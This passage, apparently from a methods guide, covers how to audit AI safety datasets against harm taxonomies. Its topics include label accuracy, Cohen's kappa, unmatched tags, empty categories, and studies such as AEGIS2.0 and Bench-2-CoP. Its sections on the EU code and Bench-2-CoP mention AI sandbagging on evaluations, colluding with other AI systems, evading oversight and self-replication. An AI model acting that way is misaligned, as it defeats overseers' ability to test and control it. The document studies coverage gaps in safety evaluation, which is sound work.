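| Operational misuses | 0.41 | 0.25–0.58 | 30 |
| Fundamental rights | 0.39 | 0.24–0.56 | 31 |

Weighting each category's accuracy by its share of all the prompts gives an overall accuracy of roughly 86%. The team doesn't report this figure, and it would have been misleading because it mostly reflects sexual content and benign prompts. Many of the prompts under fundamental rights belonged in several categories, so the team recommends letting future labelers choose more than one.

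The new labels often differed from the old ones. The model relabeled most prompts that dataset makers had filed under discrimination or bias as sexual content, and many filed under criminal activity as economic harm. Mapping the old labels by name would have left both groups in their original categories. The new label is more likely to be right for the first group, because the model was rarely wrong when it chose sexual content.

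About 49% of the prompts were sexual content, and no other harmful category had more than 7.72%. Another 25.6% were benign, and 6.56% were "harmful other". Manipulation had just 91 prompts. The sexual content figure describes the pool reliably, but it depends heavily on one dataset, SafeGenExplicit56k, whose 55,993 captions for explicit images make up 47% of all the prompts.

### Why rare categories need their own sample

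A proportional sample of 1,000 prompts from this pool would contain 0.76 manipulation prompts on average. Nearly half of such samples would contain none, so they couldn't be used to measure the model's accuracy on manipulation.

Checking one prompt is not enough to estimate a category's accuracy reliably. Bavalatti and colleagues estimate accuracy as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of correct labels and *n* is the number checked. For fundamental rights, 12 of 31 labels were correct, which gives 13/33, or 0.39. If they had checked a single manipulation prompt and found its label correct, the estimate would have been 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.99.

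A minimum of 30 prompts per category is a big improvement, though the interval for self-harm still runs from 0.45 to 0.78. An auditor needs around 100 prompts per category to get within about 10 percentage points either way, which for manipulation means reading all 91.

Overall accuracy can look good even if the judge misses a rare category entirely. In the invented dataset, 50 of the 1,000 prompts belong under suicide and self-harm. A judge that never used this category would still be right 95% of the time about whether a prompt belongs there. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

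κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For this judge both are 0.95, so kappa is 0. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with images and text, shows a milder case of this effect. GPT-4o and human annotators usually agreed on whether a response was relevant, but kappa was only 0.630 because most responses were relevant.

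A single kappa for a whole taxonomy can hide poor results in rare categories. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, report kappas of 0.75 and 0.82 for their judge, but they sampled the 597 questions by benchmark instead of by category. Comparing label totals is even weaker evidence, because a judge could label 50 hate prompts as privacy and 50 privacy prompts as hate without changing either total. *HarmThoughts* uses this kind of comparison to support its machine-made labels, showing that each label is about as common among them as among the human-made ones.

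Even a well-designed sample of the model's labels measures only precision, here the share of prompts labeled "manipulation" that really are about manipulation. It can't show how many manipulation prompts the model missed. For a rare category, the missed prompts could outnumber the ones it found. Bavalatti and colleagues estimate a precision of 0.72 for manipulation, so about 66 of the 91 prompts are probably correct. If one in 1,000 of the other 119,470 prompts were also about manipulation, that would add about 119, for a true total of around 185.

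An auditor reading prompts at random would have to read about 1,000 to find one of these. Reading prompts for which at least one of several judges chose manipulation, or whose embeddings lie close to the definition of manipulation, is more efficient. This will find some of the missing prompts but can't prove that none remain.

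## What is lost when a tag has no matching category?

Even a perfect judge will leave some tags without a category, because the people who wrote the taxonomy never saw this dataset. In the invented dataset, the 100 prompts about dependence on a companion chatbot fit none of AILuminate's hazards. If the auditor reports them as unmatched, readers lose nothing. But most audits end in a table of categories, and auditors are tempted to force every prompt into one or leave out the prompts that don't fit.

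| What the auditor does with the 100 prompts | Prompts matched | Suicide and self-harm | What readers can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports them as unmatched | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 50 | Nothing |
| Drops them | 900 of 900 (100%) | 50 | That the prompts exist |
| Forces them into the nearest hazard | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 150 | How thin that hazard is |
| Files them under "Other" | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 50 | What the prompts are about |
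| Adds a category for them | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 50 | That the original list had no place for them |

### What each choice does to the numbers

An auditor can easily drop prompts by accident. Joining the list of prompts to the mapping and keeping only the rows with a hazard removes the 100 dependence prompts without an error message. The match rate then becomes 100%, with 7 of 7 clusters matched, and nonviolent crimes grows from 45% of the dataset to 50%, although its number of prompts hasn't changed. Dividing by the original 1,000 prompts prevents this.

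Forcing the prompts into suicide and self-harm does more damage, because it changes a category that was correct before. The category grows from 50 prompts to 150, not far behind hate at 190. The 50 prompts that belong there are all about disordered eating, so the dataset has nothing on suicide. Someone might look into that gap if the count were 50, but probably not if it were 150.

Forcing prompts into a category that doesn't fit also distorts test results. Suppose a model responds safely to 90 of the 100 dependence prompts but to only 20 of the 50 about disordered eating. Its score for suicide and self-harm would be 73% (110 of 150) instead of the 40% it would get without the dependence prompts. If the auditor has kept only the hazard labels, nobody can separate the two groups without rereading all 150 prompts.

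A residual category such as "Other" leaves the named categories unchanged but doesn't show what its prompts are about. If it holds 100 prompts on one subject and the dataset later gains 40 unmatched prompts on another, the count will rise to 140 without showing that there are now two subjects. Residual categories also collect mistakes, as "harmful other" did in the text-to-image review. Keeping the original tag next to "Other" preserves the subject of each prompt, and reading a sample helps catch the mistakes.

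Adding a category keeps the most information, but it inflates the headline figures. With a new category for chatbot dependence, the dataset fills 5 of 6 categories instead of 4 of 5. The auditor wrote the sixth category after seeing 100 prompts that fit it, so it could never have been empty, and the rise from 80% to 83% isn't evidence of better coverage. Nobody else's AILuminate counts include the new category, so its count can't be compared with theirs. Counts for the 12 original hazards remain comparable as long as the auditor reports the new category separately and doesn't move prompts into it from the others. Whether a harm deserves a permanent category is a separate decision.

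### How AEGIS2.0 turned "Other" into nine categories

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset for training guard models, whose builders planned for unmatched content from the start. It contains 34,248 samples, each either a single prompt or a prompt with a response. Twelve annotators labeled most of it by hand, with at least three on each sample. The rest consists of 5,200 refusals that a language model wrote.

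The annotators worked from 12 core categories:

- hate
- sexual content
- sexual content involving minors
- suicide and self-harm
- violence
- threats
- harassment
- profanity
- guns and illegal weapons
- controlled substances
- privacy
- criminal planning and confessions

If a sample was unsafe but fitted none of these categories, annotators chose "Other" and explained why. They then either picked from a set of possible extra categories or described the hazard in free text. The team later standardized these answers into nine "fine-grained" categories: illegal activity, immoral or unethical content, unauthorized advice, political misinformation and conspiracy, fraud and deception, copyright and plagiarism, high-risk government decision making, malware, and manipulation.

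The team presents this as a way to discover new hazards, and in one sense it worked, because without an "Other" option annotators would have had to force a fraud prompt into criminal planning or mark it safe. But the annotators saw suggestions, so some of the nine categories may reflect those suggestions more than the data. Several were also new only to the core list, since AILuminate already covers fraud, intellectual property and specialized advice. "Immoral or unethical" is hardly more informative than "Other", and "illegal activity" overlaps with at least four of the core categories.

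The team calls the nine categories sparse, and "Other" stayed in the final list alongside them, so standardizing the free text didn't remove the need for a residual category. Annotators agreed about 74% of the time, but that figure covers the annotation as a whole. It doesn't show whether they used "Other" consistently or whether two people would have sorted the same free text into the same category.

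To test whether the extra categories were useful, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues trained two versions of a guard model from Llama 3.1 8B on the same samples. In one version, the instructions listed only the core categories, and the training labels replaced all nine fine-grained categories with "Other". In the other, the instructions and labels used the full list. The team then measured how well each version separated safe from unsafe content on four outside tests. The scores below are F1, averaged over three training runs.

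| Test | Core categories only | With the nine added |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation set, prompts | 0.789 | 0.759 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 0.816 | 0.833 |
| WildGuardTest, responses | 0.753 | 0.771 |
| XSTest, responses | 0.789 | 0.847 |
| Average | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Average when training also included refusals | 0.813 | 0.808 |

The average rose by 0.016, and the team concludes that free-text input was worth having. It attributes the gain to the many WildGuard prompts about things like phishing, malware and unauthorized advice, which the core list doesn't include. But the two WildGuard scores rose by less than 0.02 each, and nearly all of the gain came from XSTest, a set designed to catch models that too readily treat harmless requests as dangerous. Without XSTest, the averages would be 0.786 and 0.788. After the team added the refusals to the training data, the core list was ahead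 by 0.005, which is too small a gap to mean much.

Even if the gain is real, the experiment can't isolate its cause, because the instructions and the training labels changed together. The model may have benefited from seeing "malware" in its list of categories, or from learning to answer "malware" instead of "Other". The experiment also didn't test nine categories borrowed from another taxonomy, so it can't show that the annotators' free text contributed anything the borrowed categories would not have.

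It would be more useful for an auditor to know whether a model with only the core list misses more of the harmful content that used to fall under "Other". The four averages don't show this. A direct test would take the samples whose only harm label is one of the nine and compare how many each version flags.

### A taxonomy built from Reddit posts

Adding categories one at a time works if the list is nearly right. *Move Fast and Mend Things* instead builds a whole taxonomy from people's complaints, then checks it against an expert one. This shows which tags fit no expert category and which expert categories do not emerge from the tagged data.

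The researchers, from Google and the University of Edinburgh, started with 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, selected 575,000 that described harms from AI, summarized each one, and extracted short concepts such as "API token leaks" from the summaries. The paper reports an average of 4.89 concepts per post and 1.6 million in total. These figures are consistent only if the total excludes repeats, since 4.89 concepts per post would add up to about 2.8 million.

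The model then merged the concepts in batches of 200, over several rounds, until 43,000 remained. The researchers ranked these by how many posts they came from and gave the model the top 20,000 in a single prompt, which it arranged into a two-level hierarchy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories. The other 23,000 concepts had no influence on the hierarchy. This is the same kind of loss as in Lu and colleagues' frequency filter, and it is awkward here because the study is meant to catch emerging harms, which are rare when they first appear.

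The new taxonomy also leaves some content unmatched. When the model sorted all the posts into the new categories, 21,629 of them (3.8%) ended up in "Other". That share may be too low. The researchers had designed the first filter to miss as little as possible, and when they checked 50 posts that it had accepted, only 70% described AI harms. If that rate holds for the whole collection, around 170,000 of the posts shouldn't be there. The researchers relied on the sorting step to remove such posts, but "Other" holds only about an eighth of that number. Most of the rest probably went into named categories, so a small "Other" category can mean that posts were forced into categories they don't fit, as well as that the taxonomy is good.

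#### The comparison with the MIT taxonomy

Two researchers judged whether the Reddit taxonomy covered each of the MIT taxonomy's 24 subdomains. They found 13 covered, 8 partly covered and 3 not covered. The three not covered are power centralization, environmental harm, and AI welfare and rights. MIT's subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm is a typical partial match, because the Reddit taxonomy includes cyberattacks but not weapons. The collection contained some posts on the missing topics, but too few for those topics to be included in the hierarchy.

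The paper names four kinds of harm that it says the MIT taxonomy lacks: algorithms that treat gig workers unfairly, use of people's data for training without their consent, the burden on employees whose managers adopt AI too early, and grief when a company discontinues or changes an AI companion. But the paper's own comparison table matches the first three to MIT subdomains. It places the subcategory on gig workers under both unequal performance across groups and declining employment quality, and training-data consent under the devaluation of human effort. Many of the complaints about workplace adoption fall in a subcategory on exaggerated claims by AI vendors, which the table lists as a partial match for competitive dynamics. In all three cases, the MIT category is broader than the Reddit one, which is a broadMatch in SKOS terms.

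The comparison table puts the grief tag under no MIT subdomain, and the researchers found no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. The tag accounts for 8,477 posts, or 1.5% of the collection, and more than half of them come from three forums about ChatGPT and Character.AI. The number of grief posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. MIT's subdomain for overreliance and unsafe use covers people who depend too much on a chatbot, but not what happens to them when that chatbot is withdrawn.

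The evidence is stronger for the MIT subdomains than for the harms missing from MIT. The two researchers worked separately on the subdomains, agreed on 21 of 24 (kappa = 0.79), and settled the rest by discussion. The list of harms missing from MIT contains only examples, and nobody appears to have coded the Reddit subcategories one by one in the same way. Counting the tags that lack a category would require that coding.

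Agreement was weaker on whether the model had sorted individual posts correctly, with a kappa of only 0.309. The researchers prefer Gwet's AC₁, which also corrects for chance but is more reliable when nearly all the answers are the same. Its value was 0.645. After discussion, the researchers judged 89.2% of the model's labels correct. That figure is precision, so it doesn't account for any posts on grief or dependence that the model filed elsewhere.

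#### What Reddit can't show

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and the researchers didn't test how well the model handles other languages. They also left out all comments and all posts under 50 words. They chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm during the last two months of the period, so a forum that discussed some harm in early 2025 and then went quiet may be missing. The counts therefore show that people report a harm, but they don't measure how common it is.

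The tags also depend on who writes the posts, and in over 70% of the posts the writer is the person harmed. People rarely trace a polluted river or a concentration of economic power back to a particular AI product, and someone who used a chatbot to plan an attack is unlikely to post a complaint about it. Such harms would be missing from the tags even if they were serious and widespread. The Reddit taxonomy is useful for finding harms that experts have overlooked, but it would be a poor replacement for their lists.

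### When "no risk" means "not this risk"

A system can also lose unmatched content without deliberately dropping anything. Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) is a set of guard models for AI agents, which can run code and use other software as well as write text. Its taxonomy has seven broad domains, five for users' requests and two for agents' responses. Each domain has its own small yes-or-no classifier.

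To train each classifier, the team needed examples labeled "no". Some were harmless, but many were risky samples from the other domains. The malicious code classifier, for instance, was trained on 162,414 of these risky samples. This is sensible, because a request for someone's medical records is dangerous without being malicious code. The team left out any sample that also belonged to the classifier's own domain, so that it wouldn't be wrongly labeled "no".

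If one classifier misses a harmful request, no harm is done as long as another flags it. All the request classifiers run at the same time, and the one for stealing sensitive information should catch the medical records. But the taxonomy deliberately leaves out violence, pornography and drugs, which the team regards as a matter for ordinary content filters, so none of the five classifiers should flag a request for help with selling drugs. Likewise, a training sample that matches no domain is labeled "No_Risk". A developer who also runs a content filter loses nothing, but one who takes "No_Risk" literally and runs no other filter would treat the drug request as harmless.

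The team's design also makes the gap fairly easy to close, because a new domain needs only a new small classifier and no retraining of the main model. The team reports strong results from adding one for content safety.

An auditor can run into the same problem by asking a judge one yes-or-no question per hazard. The 100 dependence prompts would get a "no" for each of the five hazards in the audit, exactly as a harmless prompt would. To tell them apart, the auditor should do three things:

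- Record each answer as "not in this category", never as "no risk".
- Check the other seven AILuminate hazards before calling a prompt unmatched, since it might belong to one that the audit left out.
- Ask a final question about every prompt that got only noes, namely whether it's harmful in some other way.

Someone should check the answers to that last question by hand.

### Noise, out of scope or a missing harm?

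An auditor might fairly object that most unmatched tags don't deserve this much attention, because taggers produce plenty of labels that name no harm, such as "text message writing" for the fake bank message. In the Reddit study, 45% of the posts fall under user frustration, and the researchers admit that many of these are routine complaints that a company could fix through normal product improvements. A safety taxonomy doesn't need a category for problems like slow loading times.

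Counting won't separate the noise from the rest. The Reddit collection has 99,458 posts about minor annoyances and 5,393 about severe mental health crises and chatbots that encourage self-harm. An auditor who kept only the biggest unmatched tags would keep the wrong ones. It works better to read a sample of the prompts under each tag, perhaps 20, and ask four questions:

1. **Could a response that complies hurt someone?** If not, the tag is noise for the purposes of a harm audit, or it describes a topic or tactic and belongs in another column.
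2. **Does a second tagger find the same thing?** Another person or model should tag the prompts without seeing the first set of tags. If nothing similar comes back, the cluster may be an accident of the first tagger's wording.
3. **Does a general rule in the taxonomy exclude it?** If so, it's out of scope, and the auditor should quote the rule.
4. **Does an independent source describe the harm?** This strengthens the case, but a "no" shouldn't settle it, because a new harm won't be on anyone's list yet.

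A tag that passes the first two questions and falls under no exclusion rule is probably a missing harm. The rule should be written before the tag appears, since it is easy to invent a reason afterward to leave out an inconvenient result. *SingGuard-NSFA* is a good model. It first limited its taxonomy to risks visible in a single message, then compared it with three OWASP lists of security threats. The taxonomy covered 8 of 10 items on one list, 8 of 17 on another and 6 of 10 on the third. According to the paper, all the missing items fall outside that limit.

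A real harm can be out of scope for a dataset of harmful prompts. Grief over a discontinued AI companion, for example, clearly causes suffering and has no category in the MIT taxonomy. But it results from a company's decision to retire a model, not from anything the model writes in response to a prompt, so no set of prompts could test for it.

Chatbot dependence is harder to judge. A response that encourages a lonely user to give up on other people could do harm, so the cluster passes the first question, and 100 prompts on such a specific subject would very likely pass the second. AILuminate's rule against counting cumulative effects excludes much of the harm, but perhaps not a single response as bad as that one. Independent sources also describe the harm. MIT's subdomain covers it, and the Reddit study found 19,100 posts about addiction to AI, dependency and over-reliance. The auditor should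 therefore report the 100 prompts as a real harm that is mostly outside AILuminate's scope, and keep them in the denominator.

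## What does a category with no tags show?

In the invented dataset, no tag cluster maps to AILuminate's indiscriminate weapons hazard, so the auditor's table shows 0 for it. The 0 could mean that nobody wrote a prompt about chemical or nuclear weapons, as readers will probably conclude, or that the dataset contains such prompts but they were lost somewhere between tagging and mapping.

### Five explanations for an empty category

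| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The dataset has no such content | Search the raw items, starting from the category's definition |
| The tagger gave the content another name | Look at the tags on any items the search finds |
| Cleaning deleted rare tags | Search the tag list as it stood before cleaning |
| Somebody filtered the data earlier | Compare the dataset with its sources and read how its makers chose items |
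| Items of this type can't express the category | Try to write one item that would belong there |

An auditor who picks the wrong explanation may pay for new prompts when the old ones only needed a different tag.

Taggers are most likely to use a name other than the category's when an item doesn't look harmful. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a safety benchmark with prompts for all 314 of AIR 2024's most detailed categories. In one prompt, for automated decision making, the model is a bank's assistant and has to decide on a $50,000 loan given the applicant's credit score, income and debts. A tagger would probably write "loan application" and "credit assessment". Neither tag names a harm, so an auditor who maps only harm tags would leave automated decision making empty even though the dataset has a prompt for it.

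Cleaning tags in the wrong order can delete a whole subject. Lu and colleagues dropped every tag with fewer than 20 occurrences before they merged tags with similar meanings. Suppose 60 prompts ask about nerve agents, and the tagger labels 15 of them "sarin synthesis", 15 "nerve gas", 15 "chemical weapon" and 15 "toxic agent production". Merging would produce a cluster of 60, but the filter removes all four tags first. The same cut-off would remove the invented dataset's drug dealing tag, which covers only ten prompts. For a safety audit, it's better to merge first and keep the rare tags.

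Earlier filtering is harder to spot because the content is missing from the dataset itself. A company may have run a moderation filter before releasing its data, or the model that generated the prompts may have refused to write about weapons. If the dataset's makers still have the unfiltered version, the auditor can recover the content instead of commissioning new prompts. To find the step responsible, the auditor can send a few known weapons prompts through the whole process and see where they disappear.

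Some categories describe what a model does, which a prompt can't show by itself. The European Union has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), counts it as deception if a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. A model could do this on an ordinary maths question, so nobody can tell from the question alone whether it tests for deception. The code also lists "colluding" with other AI systems, which a test with one model and one question can't reveal. A prompt can show the category of indiscriminate weapons, for example by asking how to make nerve gas.

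### Searching the raw items

The most useful check ignores the tags and goes back to the prompts. For indiscriminate weapons, an auditor could search in four steps:

1. **Search for words.** For each type of weapon in AILuminate's definition, the search terms should include the names of agents and materials, slang, common misspellings, and translations if the dataset has several languages.
2. **Search by meaning.** The auditor writes about ten example prompts and reads the items whose embeddings lie closest to them. This finds prompts that use none of the search terms.
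3. **Ask a judge about every item.** A language model gets the full definition and decides whether a response that complied with the prompt would fall under it. The instructions should tell it to flag doubtful cases, and a person should read everything it flags.
4. **Read a random sample of what remains.** This puts a limit on how much the other steps could have missed.

If the search finds weapons prompts, their tags usually show what went wrong. A prompt tagged "chemistry question" suggests a naming problem, while a prompt with no surviving tag suggests that cleaning removed it. If the search finds nothing, the auditor should record the search terms, the judge and the number of items read next to the NoTermFound entry, so that readers know what the zero is based on.

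For a dataset of 1,000 prompts, it would be simpler to read them all. Larger collections need some statistics.

### How much can zero hits rule out?

Suppose the 1,000 invented prompts are a random sample from a collection of 200,000, and a careful reader finds none about weapons. If a share *p* of the collection is about weapons, each random prompt has a 1 − *p* chance of being about something else. The chance that all *n* prompts in the sample are about something else is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

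(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is simply:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a sample of 1,000 prompts contains no weapons prompts, the bound is 0.3%, or 600 prompts in the collection of 200,000. The collection could therefore still contain several hundred. To lower the bound to 20 prompts, someone would have to read about 30,000, so the targeted searches should come first.

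The formula works only for random samples. A keyword search with no results gives no bound, because the result depends on which words the auditor thought of.

The bound also holds only if the judge recognizes every weapons prompt. If the judge recognizes only a fraction *r* of them (its recall), the chance of a hit on any one item is *rp* instead of *p*, and the bound becomes 3/(*rn*).

| Judge's recall | Upper bound on the share | Prompts in 200,000 |
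|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 600 |
| 80% | 0.375% | 750 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 1,200 |
| 10% | 3% | 6,000 |

An auditor can estimate recall by mixing known weapons prompts into the data. If the judge finds 16 out of 20, its recall is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 56% to 94%. At 56% recall, the collection could contain about 1,070 weapons prompts. Recall on real prompts may be even lower, because test prompts written by someone who has just read the definition are probably easier to recognize. If nobody has tested the judge on the category, its recall could be close to zero, and the sample sets no useful limit on how many such prompts the collection contains.

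### The empty categories in Bench-2-CoP

The best-known finding of *Bench-2-CoP*, from August 2025, is a set of empty categories. Prandi and colleagues wanted to know whether the tests that AI developers cite cover the risks in the EU code. They looked through the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for commonly used benchmarks, then analyzed six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total:

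- MMLU, with exam questions on 57 subjects (115,700 questions)
- BBQ, on social bias (58,492)
- CommonsenseQA, on everyday reasoning (10,962)
- Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (6,511)
- Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, written by experts (2,500)
- TruthfulQA, designed to draw out false statements (790)

None of the five developers' documents mentioned HLE. The team added it to see whether a newer benchmark would do better.

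The team's taxonomy had 13 capabilities, which are things a model can do, and nine propensities, which are things it tends to do. Five researchers labeled a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark. They first labeled 20 questions together in a two-hour session. At least two of them then labeled a fifth of the sample independently, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. The paper gives no figure for how often they agreed before the discussion.

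The team tried three language models as judges on this sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the human labels, with kappas of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. It then labeled every question in the six benchmarks and could assign several categories to each.

| Questions | Categories (P = propensity, C = capability) |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Hallucination (P, 104,640); discriminatory bias (P, 56,249); unreliable performance (P, 36,258) |
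| 1,000 to 10,000 | Processing several modalities, such as text and images (C, 9,502); using capabilities harmfully (P, 1,857); lawlessness (P, 1,353) |
| 100 to 999 | Long-term planning (C, 851); misalignment (P, 813); manipulation (C, 642); controlling physical systems (C, 277); tool use (C, 191); learning new tasks (C, 169) |
| 1 to 99 | Offensive cyber (C, 31); chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, or CBRN (C, 17); power-seeking (P, 15); self-reasoning (C, 11); autonomy (C, 5) |
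| 0 | Evading human oversight (C); self-replication and self-improvement (C); AI research and development (C); colluding with other AI systems (P); conflict or poor coordination with them (P) |

These counts come from the paper's overall summary. Its detailed tables differ slightly (they list 106,680 questions for hallucination, for instance) but have the same five zeros. About 93% of the labels fall in the three biggest categories. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks can't provide enough evidence of compliance on their own.

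#### How reliable are the zeros?

The judge labeled every question, so there is no sampling error, and a category with no tags is wrong only if the judge missed questions that belong in it. The judge's overall recall for capabilities was 0.76. If there were three self-replication questions, the judge would miss all of them only about 1% of the time, assuming the same recall applied to them and its misses were independent.

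The paper doesn't give recall for individual categories, and 597 questions are too few to measure it for the rare ones. Based on the judge's counts, a sample this size would contain 0.05 CBRN questions on average, so there was roughly a one in 20 chance of getting even one. If the researchers found no questions about self-replication in the sample, the six benchmarks could still contain up to about 980, according to the 3/*n* formula and treating the sample as a simple random one.

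Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would hold even with a substantial error rate. They are probably right, because it's hard to imagine an exam question that tests whether a model can copy itself to another computer. But this reasoning rests on a judgment about what these benchmarks are like, and a good overall kappa adds little support for it.

The zeros also have different causes. A question put to a single model can't test collusion or conflict between AI systems, so those two categories would stay empty however many questions the benchmarks had. A written question could test knowledge of machine learning research, but whether it counts under AI research and development depends on how broadly the judge interprets that category, which the judge's prompt defined only as "Automating AI research/creation".

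The near-zero counts are less reliable. If the judge wrongly assigned CBRN to one question in 10,000, it would produce about 19 false labels, more than the 17 it found. The four smallest nonzero capabilities have 64 labels between them, which someone could check in an hour or two, but the paper doesn't report that anyone did.

Some of the larger counts look wrong. The team says most of the 9,502 questions about multiple modalities only describe something visual in words, such as a diagram in a geometry problem. These questions don't test whether a model can process images. Without them, a category that seems well covered might be nearly empty.

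The count for harmful use of capabilities also looks suspicious. Nearly all of it comes from HLE, where the detailed tables show 1,852 questions each for harmful use and hallucination. The judge may have routinely attached both labels to the same questions. It assigned only the planning label to the one HLE question printed in full, a puzzle about pushing a boulder around a grid. Prandi and colleagues take the high count as a sign that HLE prioritizes harmful use, but a labeling error seems at least as likely.

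Such an error would barely have shown in the validation sample. The sample contained 30 HLE questions, about 22 of which would have carried the harmful use label. Since the whole sample had roughly 650 propensity labels, 22 wrong ones would lower overall precision by only about three percentage points.

#### The choice of benchmarks

None of the six benchmarks was built specifically to test dangerous capabilities. The team's table of tests that developers use includes SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluation that OpenAI and Anthropic cite, but the team left it out of the analysis without explaining why. The low CBRN count therefore results partly from the team's choice of benchmarks, much as an earlier filter can cause a gap.

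Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that six benchmarks aren't the whole field and that companies also commission specialized tests, often confidentially. They reply that tests outside standard public reporting can't close a gap in public evidence. That is a fair point about confidential tests, but it doesn't explain why they left out SecureBio.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a wider view by listing tests aimed at the code's main risks. They include Meta's CyberSecEval for cyberattacks, RAND's work on benchmarks of biological knowledge, and OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to persuade another to hand over money. Vanschoren also cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations. Some of them cover power-seeking, a topic on which the judge in *Bench-2-CoP* found only 15 questions.

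Vanschoren still considers the coverage limited. He describes cybersecurity testing as fairly mature, but says tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. His one example for loss of control is the research group METR's measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own. This measures autonomy, and a model could do well on it without trying to evade oversight. So specialized tests cover some of the categories that are thinly covered in *Bench-2-CoP*, but his list doesn't show that they cover all five empty ones.

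### Do the categories match the final EU code?

The categories in *Bench-2-CoP* don't quite match the final code of practice, which has 14 capabilities and 10 propensities, one more of each than the paper. According to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final version came out on 10 July 2025, about a month before the paper.

The missing capability, the ability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", isn't among the paper's zeros because the judge never had it as an option. An auditor should report it as "not checked", not as an empty category. A smaller difference is that the code separates misalignment with human intent from misalignment with human values, while the paper combines them, so its 813 questions can't show whether one of the two is empty.

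Some definitions also differ. The code's CBRN entry also covers acquiring or spreading other weapons of this kind, but the judge's prompt lists only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code's entry on hallucination includes misinformation and obscuring sources, while the prompt's definition is "Generating false information". These differences probably don't affect the five categories with no tags, whose names closely match those in the code.

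An empty category in this list isn't necessarily a breach of the code. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that developers must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. The capabilities and propensities are possible *sources* of risk that developers must consider, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* describes the list as non-exhaustive. The code doesn't require a public benchmark for each entry. Vanschoren, working from the third draft, notes that it also accepts methods such as simulations and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. These methods would be more informative than exam questions for assessing whether a model evades oversight.

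### Gaps in three benchmarks from 2024

In an earlier comparison, Zeng and colleagues mapped three benchmarks of harmful prompts onto the 45 third-level categories of AIR 2024. HarmBench covered 12 categories and HEx-PHI covered 23. Even SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier datasets, covered only 32. Twenty-one categories appeared in at most one benchmark, and at least eight of these appeared in none, including automated decision making, non-consensual nudity, unfair market practices and two kinds of discrimination.

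The paper doesn't describe searching the individual prompts. The team left out some other benchmarks because they lacked detailed risk categories, which suggests that the team mainly compared category lists. If so, some of the gaps may only be differences in naming. A collection built from eight safety datasets could easily contain prompts about discrimination under a heading such as toxicity, and only a search of the prompts would show whether it does. The team was also introducing its own benchmark to fill these gaps, so it had no particular reason to look for prompts that would close them.

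At least one of the gaps mattered. Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models on their new benchmark of 5,694 prompts, and automated decision making was among the categories the models refused least. When asked to judge whether someone qualified for credit, most models gave a decision without warning against using it in practice. None of the three older benchmarks had a category that would have revealed this.

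These figures describe benchmarks as they stood in 2024. The new benchmark covers every AIR 2024 category only because its makers wrote prompts to fit the list, so this isn't evidence about other datasets. Two later studies don't update the counts of 12, 23 and 32, because the text-to-image review described earlier used AIR 2024's broader second-level categories and *Bench-2-CoP* used the EU's list on a different set of benchmarks.

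### A topic model applied to WildGuardMix

Auditors can also look for gaps without mapping anything, by using software to group the texts by subject. In the paper on AEGIS2.0, the NVIDIA dataset described in the previous section, Ghosh and colleagues did this with WildGuardMix, a rival dataset of 92,000 samples. They report that it has too little on child sexual abuse and on suicide and self-harm. If so, a guard model trained on WildGuardMix might miss such content.

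They used BERTopic, a program that groups texts with similar meanings and lists the words typical of each group. From its output, they listed five topics common in both datasets, five common in AEGIS2.0 but rare in WildGuardMix, and five common in WildGuardMix but rare in AEGIS2.0.

The topics listed as rare in WildGuardMix are social issues such as racism and immigration, politics, relationships and marriage, music, and the dark web and piracy. Neither child sexual abuse nor suicide is among them. The closest entry is "health and wellness", which includes mental health and is on the list of topics that both datasets cover well. The two harms might have ranked just below the top five, but the published lists don't support the claim.

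Even a longer list would have limits. BERTopic groups texts by subject, so harmful and harmless items can share a topic. And a topic counts as rare in WildGuardMix only because AEGIS2.0 has more of it, so WildGuardMix could still contain hundreds of examples.

Ghosh and colleagues say they used topic modeling because WildGuardMix labels its samples only as safe or unsafe. But the GuardZoo team later worked with named harm categories from the same dataset, so a direct count may have been possible. If the two harms really are rare in WildGuardMix, part of the reason could be that GPT-4 generated 85% of the training samples, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests may write little about child abuse or suicide. Searching the 92,000 samples using the definitions of the two categories would test the claim much more directly.

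## How does a many-to-one mapping hide gaps?

When a mapping puts several tag clusters into one category, a single common subject can make the whole category look full and hide gaps within it. An entirely empty category is easier to notice because it appears as a zero in the auditor's table.

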